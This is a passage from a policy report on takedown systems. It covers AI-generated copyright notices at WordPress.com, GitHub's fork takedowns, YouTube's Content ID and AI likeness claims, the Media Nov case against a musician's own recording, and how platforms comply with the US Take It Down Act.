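Without Enforcity's 838 notices, the total would have fallen from 2,016 in late 2024 to 1,593 instead of rising 20%. Automattic would still have rejected about 79% of those 1,593, so AI-generated notices made an existing problem worse.

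Automattic contacted Enforcity several times from September 2025. The notices continued into January 2026, then stopped for at least some weeks. Enforcity described itself as an AI-powered service and blamed "technical or URL-structure factors" for rejections. It said it was improving its checks and looking into whether someone had sent notices in its name without permission. It also said Google had removed 95.6% of the URLs it reported there.

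Automattic suspects that senders get paid for the number of reports, whatever their quality. Enforcity doesn't quite fit that description because it charges a monthly subscription, but high totals may still help it attract subscribers. Its website advertises more than 350 million removals.

### How one GitHub notice reaches thousands of copies

A GitHub repository is a folder that holds a project's files and their history. Other users can copy the whole repository into their own accounts with a few clicks. Programmers use these copies, called forks, to suggest changes or to develop their own version.

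GitHub used to disable every fork when it disabled the original, according to GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*. It changed this rule because many forks differ from the original in important ways. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, the sender now has to investigate the forks and name each one that infringes, with two exceptions:

- If the sender named every fork that existed when they sent the notice, GitHub also applies a valid claim to forks made since then.
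- If the original and its forks add up to more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them after the sender swears to having checked a representative number and to believing that "all or most" of the forks infringe as much as the original.

The second exception saves the sender from checking thousands of near-identical copies. It also allows some over-blocking, because "most" means that some of the forks may not infringe.

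Van der Sar reported in November 2026, in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, that GitHub had processed a single notice against the project's entire network of more than 100,000 repositories. That is more than twice the number affected by all of GitHub's notices in 2025. The notice, from a company called Web Sheriff, targeted four files in Wand-Enhancer, a tool that unlocks the paid features of Wand, an app for cheating in single-player games. If 95% of the forks had contained those files, the notice would still have covered about 5,000 that did not. The original project stayed online without the four files, although its developer has since retired it.

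August and November accounted for almost half of GitHub's 2025 total of 47,228 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. A few notices against projects with many forks probably also explain those two months' totals, so the average of about 18 repositories per notice doesn't describe a typical notice.

GitHub is more careful in other parts of its process. If a notice concerns only some files, GitHub gives the owner about one business day to change or delete them before disabling the repository. Lawyers and engineers look more closely at claims that a project breaks copy protection, and they leave the project up if they can't decide. GitHub received 645 of these claims in 2025, up from 63 in 2020. One of the 2020 claims, from the US record industry's trade body, was against youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos,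 which GitHub removed and later restored.

GitHub also posts the valid notices it receives in a public repository, without personal details, so anyone can read what the sender claimed. Outsiders can't check a copyright refusal from Sora or Seedance this way.

### What GitHub says *Cox v. Sony* changed

Before the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony*, GitHub warned that a loss for Cox, the internet provider, would lead platforms to remove too much. It argued that even a faulty notice makes a platform aware of an alleged infringement. If awareness were enough for liability, rejecting a notice would be a legal risk, and a cautious platform would remove the material instead. GitHub said it processes hundreds of takedowns a month but also receives thousands of notices that are automated, incomplete or inaccurate.

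The Court ruled for the provider on 25 March 2026, and GitHub called the decision a "landmark victory". The ruling endorsed the standard that GitHub, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and Pinterest had supported in a joint brief, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). GitHub said in its April *Developer policy update* that a service isn't automatically liable without evidence that it meant to encourage or materially contribute to infringement. This is a little looser than the Court's test, which requires inducement or a service tailored to infringement.

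The ruling gives GitHub more freedom to leave a project online when a notice looks doubtful. TorrentFreak doesn't expect GitHub to change its policy fundamentally, and GitHub still says in that policy that the DMCA's safe harbor is important to the company. The 2025 figures can't show any effect of the ruling because they all predate it. GitHub processed the Wand-Enhancer notice against the whole network about eight months after the ruling, so wide takedowns have not ended.

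### Why the removal rates can't be ranked

TorrentFreak's *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year* compared that figure, for 2020, with rejection rates of 27% at Reddit, roughly 10% at Google and under 0.5% at Bing. These rates are not a reliable ranking of the services from strict to lenient because, as the article noted, WordPress.com doesn't report URLs and the others do.

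| Service and period | What it counts | Total | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search, 2025 | Reported URLs | About 5 billion | 54% removed, 35% blocked in advance |
| Bing, January–June 2026 | URLs in requests that passed a first check | 254.7 million | 99.71% accepted |
| WordPress.com, July–December 2025 | Notices | 2,431 | 86% rejected |
| GitHub, 2025 | Notices processed, and repositories affected | 2,661 notices, 47,228 repositories | No rejection rate |

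The same decisions can produce a high or low removal rate, depending on whether a service counts notices or URLs. Suppose a service receives ten notices. One comes from a film studio and lists 991 pirated copies, and the other nine each list one harmless page. If the service judges all of them correctly, it rejects 90% of the notices but removes 99.1% of the URLs.

The services also start counting at different points. Microsoft leaves out requests that fail a preliminary review, which helps explain why Bing accepts nearly all the rest. GitHub's count of 2,661 apparently excludes the thousands of flawed notices GitHub mentions elsewhere. WordPress.com includes such notices, and they make up most of its total.

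Enforcity's notices had very different results at Google and Automattic. Enforcity says Google removed 95.6% of the URLs it reported. Automattic found nothing to act on in 838 Enforcity notices. Both figures could be correct, because Enforcity sent the two services different links and only the Google figure counts URLs.

None of these rates is a false positive rate, because a low rejection rate could mean either that senders are accurate or that the service hardly checks. Finding out would require checking a sample of the removed pages, as the 2016 study checked a sample of requests.

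### Few people contest a removal

The DMCA relies on uploaders to correct wrongful removals with counter-notices, but few uploaders send them. WordPress.com received six counter-notices in the second half of 2024, equal to 1.8% of the valid notices. At GitHub, senders retracted or users contested 35 of just over 2,000 notices in 2023, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024). According to the 2016 study, services described the procedure as impractical and seldom used.

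Uploaders may stay silent even when a removal is wrong, so these numbers are not reassuring. A counter-notice reveals the uploader's identity to the complainant and may lead to a lawsuit. Someone who posted an old essay or a small program may decide not to take the risk, even if they are sure they would win.

An easier way to appeal may reveal more mistakes. Adobe lets users appeal through a form or by email. In 2025 it received 1,832 appeals from the EU, reversed its decision in 938 and upheld it in 413. Most of those appeals probably weren't about copyright, since Adobe's largest category of removals on Behance was suspected fraud and phishing.

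## YouTube: automated claims, appeals and AI likeness requests

YouTube's Content ID system made 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, and uploaders disputed about 0.5% of them. Formal removal requests are much rarer but do more damage. In October 2026, YouTube removed the musician Samantha Shokin's own recording of a folk song because of one such request, and it rejected both of her appeals. YouTube also lets people search for AI-made copies of their faces and ask YouTube to remove them. In August 2026, it announced four grounds on which uploaders can dispute the resulting claims.

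### Claims, removal requests and strikes

Content ID compares the fingerprints of new uploads with those of reference files, such as recordings a record label has given YouTube. When an upload matches, YouTube applies the policy the label chose in advance. The label can block the video, or leave it up and either collect the advertising revenue or track its viewing figures.

Rights holders chose to monetize the video in more than 90% of claims in 2025, so most claimed videos stay online. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a claim doesn't usually affect the uploader's channel. However, YouTube blocks any Short (a short vertical video) of one to three minutes while a claim on it is active, whatever policy the rights holder chose.

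A removal request is a formal takedown notice. Any copyright owner can send one through a web form, while only 7,626 approved rights holders have access to Content ID. If YouTube accepts the request, it takes the video down and gives the channel a copyright strike. YouTube can close a channel that gets repeated strikes.

A disputed Content ID claim can turn into a removal request:

1. The uploader disputes the claim. The claimant has 30 days to release it, uphold it or send a removal request, and the claim expires if the claimant doesn't answer.
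2. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant has seven days to respond. When a claim blocks the video, the uploader can go straight to this step, as YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* explains.
3. A claimant who rejects the appeal can send a removal request. If it is valid, the video comes down and the channel gets a strike.
4. The uploader can send a counter-notification, YouTube's name for the DMCA counter-notice. If YouTube accepts it, the claimant has to sue or the video returns.

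In the first two steps, the claimant decides whether its own claim was right. An uploader who is sure of winning still has to risk a strike to take the dispute beyond the claimant.

### Why a 0.5% dispute rate is not an error rate

The latest official figures come from YouTube's transparency report for 2025, which TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* summarised.

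| Content ID in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51% of claims) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | About 8.7 million (67.42% of disputes) |
| Claims that reached the point where the rights holder had to sue | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | Fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time.

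YouTube has cited low dispute rates as a sign that errors are rare. The digital rights group EFF, responding to the company's 2021 figures, argued that many creators don't dispute claims because they fear losing their channels. Others may not think a dispute is worth the trouble, especially over a personal video that earns nothing.

The 67% isn't an error rate either, because a claim that expires when the claimant doesn't reply may have been valid. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), a dispute counts as resolved in the claimant's favour if the claimant upholds its own claim, although nobody neutral has reviewed it.

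Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, tested Content ID by uploading several thousand videos in private mode. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They considered the technology advanced and blamed the over-blocking on copyright trolls, who make claims they have no right to make.

The researchers chose what to upload, so their rates don't describe YouTube as a whole. But they give an idea of how many mistaken claims could go undisputed when the dispute rate is low. Suppose 9,500 of every 10,000 videos with music contain protected music and the audit's rates apply to all 10,000. Content ID would correctly flag 5,225 videos and wrongly flag 225, so about 4% of its claims would be mistakes. Of 2.5 billion claims, that would be roughly 100 million, more than ten times the number that uploaders got reversed.

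In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests made through its web form to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. Uploaders contested 9.9% of web-form removals, or about 267,000, compared with under 2% at GitHub and WordPress.com. The rate may be higher on YouTube because a removal there can cost people income as well as give them a strike.

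### The claim on Samantha Shokin's recording

During the pandemic, Shokin recorded a 50-second version of "Bre Petrunko", a traditional Bulgarian song. She later put it on YouTube, where it reached 125,000 views. In October 2026 she found that the video was gone. A company called Media Nov Records had claimed the copyright, according to *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026), published by 404 Media.

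Media Nov describes itself as a music distributor and advertises automated takedowns and "AI-powered content recognition". It told 404 Media that it runs 500 YouTube channels. The four channels the outlet examined had hundreds of videos of looping electronic music over AI-generated pictures, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov's website dates the company to 1996, but the Irish company register shows it was incorporated in October 2025.

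Shokin sent two counter-notifications. YouTube rejected both, replying the second time that it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason" for filing one. It told her to contact the copyright holder, which in practice meant Media Nov. Media Nov ignored both her and Loopmasters, which sells her recording in a sample pack and pays her royalties.

Media Nov replied to Gault, then asked Shokin for her original audio files and other proof of ownership. Minutes later, it withdrew its removal request. The company said the video had "not generated revenue or received views", according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). It also said it was not giving up any rights and intended to take legal action. The video was back about 24 hours later.

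Media Nov had filed a removal request rather than a Content ID claim, which would probably have left the video up. The strike and the counter-notifications are part of the removal procedure.

Media Nov never told 404 Media which work in its catalogue had triggered the request. The sample pack may explain the request. DJs had used Shokin's voice in dozens of tracks, and if one of those was in Media Nov's catalogue, its software could have found the same voice in both recordings and mistaken the original for the copy.

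The company's one reasonable legal point was that rights in an arrangement are separate from rights in a recording. The composer Philip Koutev popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963, but Media Nov didn't show that it controlled that arrangement or that Shokin had used it.

### Where a check would have caught the mistake

YouTube could have asked Media Nov for evidence of ownership before removing anything. The video was several years older than the company. A new company can buy old recordings, so the age gap didn't disprove the claim, but it was a good reason to ask which recording Media Nov owned and how it had acquired it. Media Nov could also have checked this before sending the request.

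Checking the counter-notification would have been easier, because YouTube didn't need to decide who owned the song. A reviewer only had to confirm that Shokin had made the required statements and forward them to Media Nov. Media Nov probably wouldn't have sued to keep the video offline, since it backed down minutes after asking for proof.

YouTube has some reason to screen counter-notifications, because pirates can send them too. In *Submit a copyright counter notification*, YouTube asks uploaders to explain why the removal was a mistake, and it may reject incomplete forms. Shokin's form may have been incomplete, but YouTube questioned her reason for filing, and "this is my own recording of a traditional song" is about as good a reason as an uploader can have.

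Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer quoted by Novaknown, said that many platforms restore material when the uploader claims to have the rights, because this carries no risk for them. That is broadly true if the platform follows the DMCA's steps. He also suspected that companies like Media Nov take down far more than they are entitled to. One case can't establish that, but it is plausible, because YouTube found false ownership claims in 6% of web-form requests.

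### Finding AI-made copies of a face

YouTube's likeness detection works somewhat like Content ID, but it looks for a person's face instead of a song. To enrol, a person must be over 18 and provide a government ID and a short selfie video. YouTube turns the video into a mathematical template of the face and scans each new upload once for a match. It doesn't scan older videos, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026).

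The tool opened in October 2025 to members of YouTube's Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. A pilot for politicians, officials and journalists followed in March 2026, and in May YouTube opened the tool to all adult creators. In December it became available to any signed-in user, even one without a channel (Gangwar, 2026, *YouTube’s likeness detection is coming to the mobile app*). YouTube has also announced voice matching, an extra layer meant to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*).

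After a match, the enrolled person decides whether to request removal on privacy grounds, send a copyright request if the video reuses their own footage, or leave the video online. YouTube warns that matches may include real footage, which it won't remove under its privacy rules.

People who haven't enrolled can still file a privacy complaint about an AI-made video they find on their own. YouTube then notifies the uploader. In 2024, uploaders had 48 hours to edit or delete the video before YouTube reviewed the complaint, according to Tubefilter (2024). Intimate images also fall under the Take It Down Act. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* forbids using someone's AI likeness to suggest that they own or endorse a channel.

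YouTube therefore checks the identity of someone who enrols a face more carefully than it seems to have checked Media Nov's ownership of a song. A face is also easier to check, because an ID and a selfie can show whose it is, while no register lists the owner of every recording.

### Disputing a likeness claim

A likeness complaint can now appear on the uploader's side as a "likeness claim", which can block the video completely. On 19 August 2026 YouTube announced that it would list these claims alongside copyright claims and add four categories for disputing them, as Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reported:

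- The person gave explicit consent, which the uploader has to document.
- The video is parody, satire or in the public interest.
- The video is authentic and nobody altered it or made it with AI.
- The person named in the claim doesn't appear in the video.

A video can receive a claim even if it is labelled as AI-generated or kept private. An advertising agency could therefore receive a claim on a draft it had shared only with its client.

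| | Content ID claim | Copyright removal request | Likeness claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Approved rights holders | Any copyright owner | The person shown or a representative |
| Effect on the video | Usually stays up | YouTube removes it | YouTube can block it |
| Strike | No, unless it becomes a removal request | Yes | No |
| Advertising money | Usually goes to the claimant | Stops | Stops if the video is blocked, with no option to share it |
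| Uploader's response | Dispute, then appeal | Counter-notification | Dispute in one of the four categories |

A false likeness claim brings no strike, so it does less harm to a channel than Media Nov's request did to Shokin's. According to Social Media Today, this should reassure creators who worry about malicious claims. The claimant also can't collect the video's advertising money, which removes one motive for false claims. But a false claim can still silence a critic if YouTube blocks the video.

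The announcement gave no deadline for reviewing disputes. Rijo noted that YouTube also didn't disclose whether a person reviews each dispute or how many succeed.

### Parody, news and look-alikes

According to YouTube's *Protecting your identity*, the company assesses a privacy complaint by considering whether the video is realistic, whether it identifies one particular person, whether viewers know it is synthetic, and whether it has value as parody, satire or public-interest material. YouTube also considers whether the video shows a public figure doing something such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate.

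Political satire can meet several of these conditions at once. For example, a realistic AI video might show a senator who supports oil subsidies recommending crude oil as a breakfast drink. The video is plainly a joke, but it also shows a public figure endorsing a product. The uploader could dispute a claim as parody, and a reviewer would have to decide whether the parody or the endorsement mattered more.

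A politician might claim that a genuine but embarrassing news clip is fake, and the uploader would then have to show that it is real. A broadcaster with the original recording could do this easily, but a passer-by who had deleted it from their phone might struggle. A report that shows a deepfake to debunk it does contain an AI-made likeness. The public-interest category seems to cover such a report, but if it is blocked a few days before an election, a successful dispute may come too late.

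Look-alikes are difficult because the software only has templates for people who have enrolled. It could match a man who resembles an enrolled actor with that actor, since it has no template of the man himself. If he filmed the video normally, he can answer that it isn't AI-made and that the actor isn't in it.

His position is weaker if he used an AI avatar of himself, a feature that YouTube introduced for Shorts in May 2026. He can't say the video is authentic footage, so he has to prove that the face is his own. If an invented character happens to look like the actor, there is no real person who could show ID to resolve the dispute, and a reviewer would have to judge whether the resemblance is too close.

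## The Take It Down Act: removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required many online services to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. It doesn't seem to have sued a platform under the Act so far, and nobody has published figures on how many removals were mistakes.

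### Which services have to comply

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images in most circumstances, and separately obliges platforms to remove them. The removal duty applies to any website, app or online service that serves the public and does at least one of two things:

- It primarily provides a forum for users' content, such as messages, videos, images, games or audio.
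- It publishes, curates, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business.

Broadband and email providers are exempt. Sites that mainly publish material they chose themselves, such as a newspaper's site with a comment section, are also exempt unless they regularly carry nonconsensual intimate images. Nonprofits have to comply too.

According to the FTC's business guidance, the Act covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries". The Act defines a forgery as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from a real one, so an obvious cartoon wouldn't qualify. Bikini and lingerie pictures don't meet the Act's definition of an intimate image either, according to *Hey Platforms*, a Techdirt article by Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI-made sexual images at Stanford. The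 Act therefore doesn't cover many of the pictures in the Grok scandal, though Pfefferkorn expects people to request their removal anyway.

### Generators with and without a public gallery

A generator that shows each picture only to the user who asked for it probably falls outside the Act. It isn't a forum, and the Act lets people report an image "published on the covered platform", which hardly describes a picture that only one person has seen. The answer changes if the service is in the business of making fake nudes. *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard white paper on reporting systems (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), found it unclear whether the Act's definition of a covered platform includes AI companies whose tools can make these images but that don't consider themselves hosts.

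FTC staff have taken a fairly broad view of which platforms are covered. In May they wrote to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools. In the letter's template, published by the FTC (2026), staff say they have "reason to believe" that the recipient is a covered platform, but add that this is not a formal determination. They don't explain which part of the definition applies. A nudify site arguably makes nonconsensual images available in the regular course of business. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to a general image tool that forbids nudity and sometimes fails to block it.

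A generator that also hosts what its users make is more likely to have to comply. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, think the definition applies service by service, so sharing content doesn't have to be the company's main business. OpenAI's Sora app, with its public feed, would probably have qualified, but OpenAI closed it 23 days before the removal duty began. Midjourney's gallery is a harder case because the FTC would have to decide whether it is a separate service or a feature of the generator, and whether a picture made by Midjourney's model counts as the user's content.

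If the Act covers a gallery, the company has to remove the reported picture from it. The Act doesn't require the company to stop its model from making a similar picture later. The Minnesota and EU bans on nudification tools address the making of such pictures.

### What a request must contain

A request must be in writing and include:

1. the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for them;
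2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, with any relevant details that would help the platform decide;
4. contact details.

The Act doesn't require proof of identity or a declaration under penalty of perjury. A victim therefore doesn't have to send her passport to a site that is displaying nude images of her, but it is also easier for someone else to impersonate her.

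Once the platform receives a valid request, it must remove the image "as soon as possible" and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists the duty to remove copies among those whose extent is still uncertain. A cropped copy may not be identical, and "known" might mean only copies the platform is already aware of. The FTC's stricter guidance tells platforms that they must find the duplicates and that victims don't have to report each one.

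The criminal part of the Act has exceptions for matters of public concern and for nudity that an adult voluntarily showed in a public or commercial setting, but the removal part does not. Going by the text alone, a politician could demand the removal of a newsworthy photo that nobody could be prosecuted for publishing.

Platforms are not liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, as long as they act on facts or circumstances that make the unlawful publication apparent. A platform that deleted every reported image without reading the request might not qualify. The risk is probably small, because most platforms' terms let them remove almost anything, which leaves the uploader with few grounds to sue.

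The Act doesn't require platforms to notify the uploader or to accept anything like the DMCA's counter-notice. Platforms may offer their own appeals.

### Enforcement since 19 May 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Automattic, but not OpenAI or Midjourney. His letters went somewhat further than the statute, as the law firm Wiley noted in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. For instance, he asked platforms to give each request a number and to tell the requester why an image had stayed up. He did not mention explaining a removal to the uploader.

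Most large platforms had a reporting form in time. Journalists checked 16 services three times between 12 and 19 May for Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, and found a way to report fake nudes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky seemed to accept reports only from people with an account. Having a form doesn't prove that a platform acts on reports. X left deepfake nudes online after researchers reported them in 2024.

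On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can complain about a platform that ignored a valid request or offers no way to make one. Each complaint can list up to five images on the same platform, according to the FTC video explaining the site. A day later, the agency sent the warning letters to the 12 nudify companies. The FTC (2026) said the companies appeared to have no removal process, and it gave them 48 hours to contact it about how they would comply.

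The $53,088 penalty is the maximum for each violation, and the Act penalises only a "failure to reasonably comply". A platform that generally handles requests properly but misses one might therefore owe nothing.

The Justice Department had secured one conviction and announced two arrests by mid-June, according to American Legal Blogger's *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026). Those cases were brought under the criminal provisions, which apply to people who publish or threaten to publish the images, so they don't show how well platforms respond to takedown requests.

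The FTC's later public work has been mostly educational. FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a consumer alert from September, repeats the advice to use the complaints site. FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) announces a December event for librarians. The agency doesn't appear to have published how many complaints it has received.

Six and a half months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of a lawsuit doesn't mean platforms are complying. The FTC may also be short of resources. Ferguson told lawmakers in 2025 that the agency would need a separate computer system to store this material during investigations, according to Biometric Update's *FTC chief warns deepfake takedown law requires urgent infrastructure overhaul*. The agency's budget that year was flat, at $425.7 million.

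### How StopNCII reduces repeat requests

A removal request covers only one platform. If someone posts the same picture on eight sites, the victim has to find eight forms, and may have to start again if someone reposts the picture from another account.

StopNCII.org is a free tool run by the Revenge Porn Helpline. According to the FTC's advice to consumers, the victim selects the image on her phone or computer, and the tool makes a digital fingerprint of it. The tool sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which scan for matches and block them. She doesn't have to show the image to anyone, and a platform can block it before it appears there.

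The FTC encourages but does not require platforms to share fingerprints of images they have removed. Fingerprints of images of adults go to StopNCII, and those of images of children go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs a separate service also called Take It Down.

Someone with a nudify tool can make 50 different pictures from one holiday photo, and each would need its own fingerprint, so Pfefferkorn worried that victims would struggle to keep up. Fingerprinting also doesn't work on platforms that don't take part, and Indicator noted that many fake nudes circulate in private groups that the victim can't see.

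Sharing fingerprints could also spread a mistake. If one platform wrongly removes a performer's own video and passes on its fingerprint, other platforms may block the video without receiving a request.

### Why victims' advocates want speed

For most victims, the most important thing a platform can do is take the image down quickly. Harlan and colleagues examined, step by step, the reporting systems of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. They found that most kept a reported image visible instead of removing it first and checking afterwards. They also criticised platforms for hiding an image only from the person who had reported it, which leaves it visible to her colleagues and family.

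Their paper cites a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which 95% of the people interviewed were dissatisfied with how platforms had responded. It also cites US government survey data indicating that more than 2.3 million women had had intimate images shared without their consent. The survey doesn't separate real images from AI-made ones.

Delay does damage that later removal can't undo, because anyone who sees the picture can save it and post it elsewhere. Pfefferkorn, who is critical of the Act, found in her research that victims fear the images will come up whenever an employer or a new partner searches for their name. She thinks a duty to take the images down and keep them down could relieve some of that fear.

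Taking down a lawful picture for a week usually does less harm than leaving a nonconsensual one up for a week. This is a good reason to accept more wrongful removals here than in copyright, but they still need to be corrected.

### The objection that anyone can have lawful images removed

Miers (2025) accepted in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that these images do serious harm but called the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Pfefferkorn objects that the deadline is very short, uploaders have no right to an appeal, and the Act has no penalty for requests made in bad faith. She expects people to misuse the Act against trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech. Critics can also cite President Trump, who told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

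Some of the criticism comes from the victims' side. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the US helpline for people whose intimate images others have shared, warned that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and is "highly susceptible to abuse". It also worried that people whose lawful images disappear could have no recourse. Harlan and colleagues report these concerns while supporting faster removal. (Crockett has advised both the Initiative and StopNCII.)

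Suppose an adult performer sells videos on a subscription site and advertises them with clips on social media. A former partner sends the social network a removal request in her name, gives a new email address and says the clips were posted without her consent. The request looks complete. The moderator can see that the clips are sexual but can't tell whether she agreed to their publication, and has 48 hours to decide.

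### What removal costs the platform

A simple calculation shows which choice would cost the platform less on average. Let *p* be the chance that a request is valid. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrongful removal costs the platform $50 in support time and goodwill, and that ignoring a valid request costs the full $53,088.

Expected cost of removing = (1 − *p*) × $50

Expected cost of leaving the image up = *p* × $53,088

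Removal is cheaper when *p* is greater than 50 / (50 + 53,088), or about 0.094%. The platform would save money by removing an image even if it expected 1,000 false requests for every valid one.

That assumes the FTC punishes every missed request, which it can't. If *q* is the chance that a missed valid request leads to the full penalty, the break-even point becomes 50 / (50 + 53,088*q*).

| Chance that a missed valid request leads to the full penalty | Removal is cheaper if the chance of validity exceeds |
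|---|---|
| 100% | 0.094% |
| 1% | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.01% | 90.4% |

The objection therefore depends a good deal on how likely a penalty is. If the chance is 1%, it still makes financial sense for a platform to grant almost any plausible removal request. If it is 0.01%, the platform would save money by leaving up most doubtful images, and victims would have more cause for complaint than uploaders. The chance may also differ between companies. Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, to face few consequences, while others rush to look compliant.

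Wrongful removal costs a platform more when it drives users away. If the performer leaves and takes $500 of business with her, the mistake costs $550 instead of $50, and the break-even point at a 1% chance of a penalty rises from 8.6% to 50.9%. But the platform's costs don't include her own lost income, however large. The risk of bad publicity favors removal, since a platform that leaves a victim's picture online may lose more than the fine.

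The calculation also leaves out the option of checking requests. Suppose a review costs $10 and is always correct, and the platform expects the full penalty for any valid request it ignores. If 10% of 10,000 requests are false, reviewing them all costs $100,000 while removing everything costs only $50,000, so the platform would remove 1,000 lawful images. If 40% are false, removing everything costs $200,000 and reviewing is cheaper. A higher share of false requests could therefore make a platform more careful, as long as its reviewers can recognise them. Reviewers can easily spot an empty page or a fully clothed photo, but they can't tell from a picture whether someone consented, so the performer's clips would probably come down even after a review.

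The 48-hour limit doesn't appear in any of these formulas. It makes careful review harder, but a platform with a month to decide would still face a large penalty for leaving up content it should have removed and lose little by removing legitimate content. A longer deadline would hurt victims without changing that imbalance. An appeal after removal would do more for the performer, who could show that the account and the clips are hers.

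Copying the DMCA's counter-notice would be a bad way to let users appeal removals. An abuser could sign a false statement and have the image back online within about two weeks unless the victim sued. Keeping the image offline while someone reviews the appeal would be safer.

### Nobody has measured wrongful removals

No platform appears to have published how many requests it has received under the Act or how many removals were wrong, and the Act doesn't require platforms to do so. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026), released on 30 June, covers only July to December 2025, before the removal duty began. If Snap keeps to the same schedule, its report on the first half of 2026 will appear around the end of December and include six weeks under the new rules.

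Pfefferkorn asked platforms to report how many requests they receive, how many they reject as invalid, how long removals take and how many they later reverse. She also wants the names of companies that send requests on victims' behalf, a business she expects to grow. Asking for these names seems sensible, given that Automattic received 838 useless copyright notices from a single sender.

Even these numbers wouldn't give the error rate, for the same reason that copyright removal rates don't. A platform that offers no appeals will also have few reversals to report. Urban and colleagues checked a sample of copyright notices, but researchers can't easily do the same here because passing victims' pictures to outsiders would repeat the harm. A platform could instead ask trained staff to recheck a random sample of its removals and contact the uploaders where that is safe, then publish only the totals.
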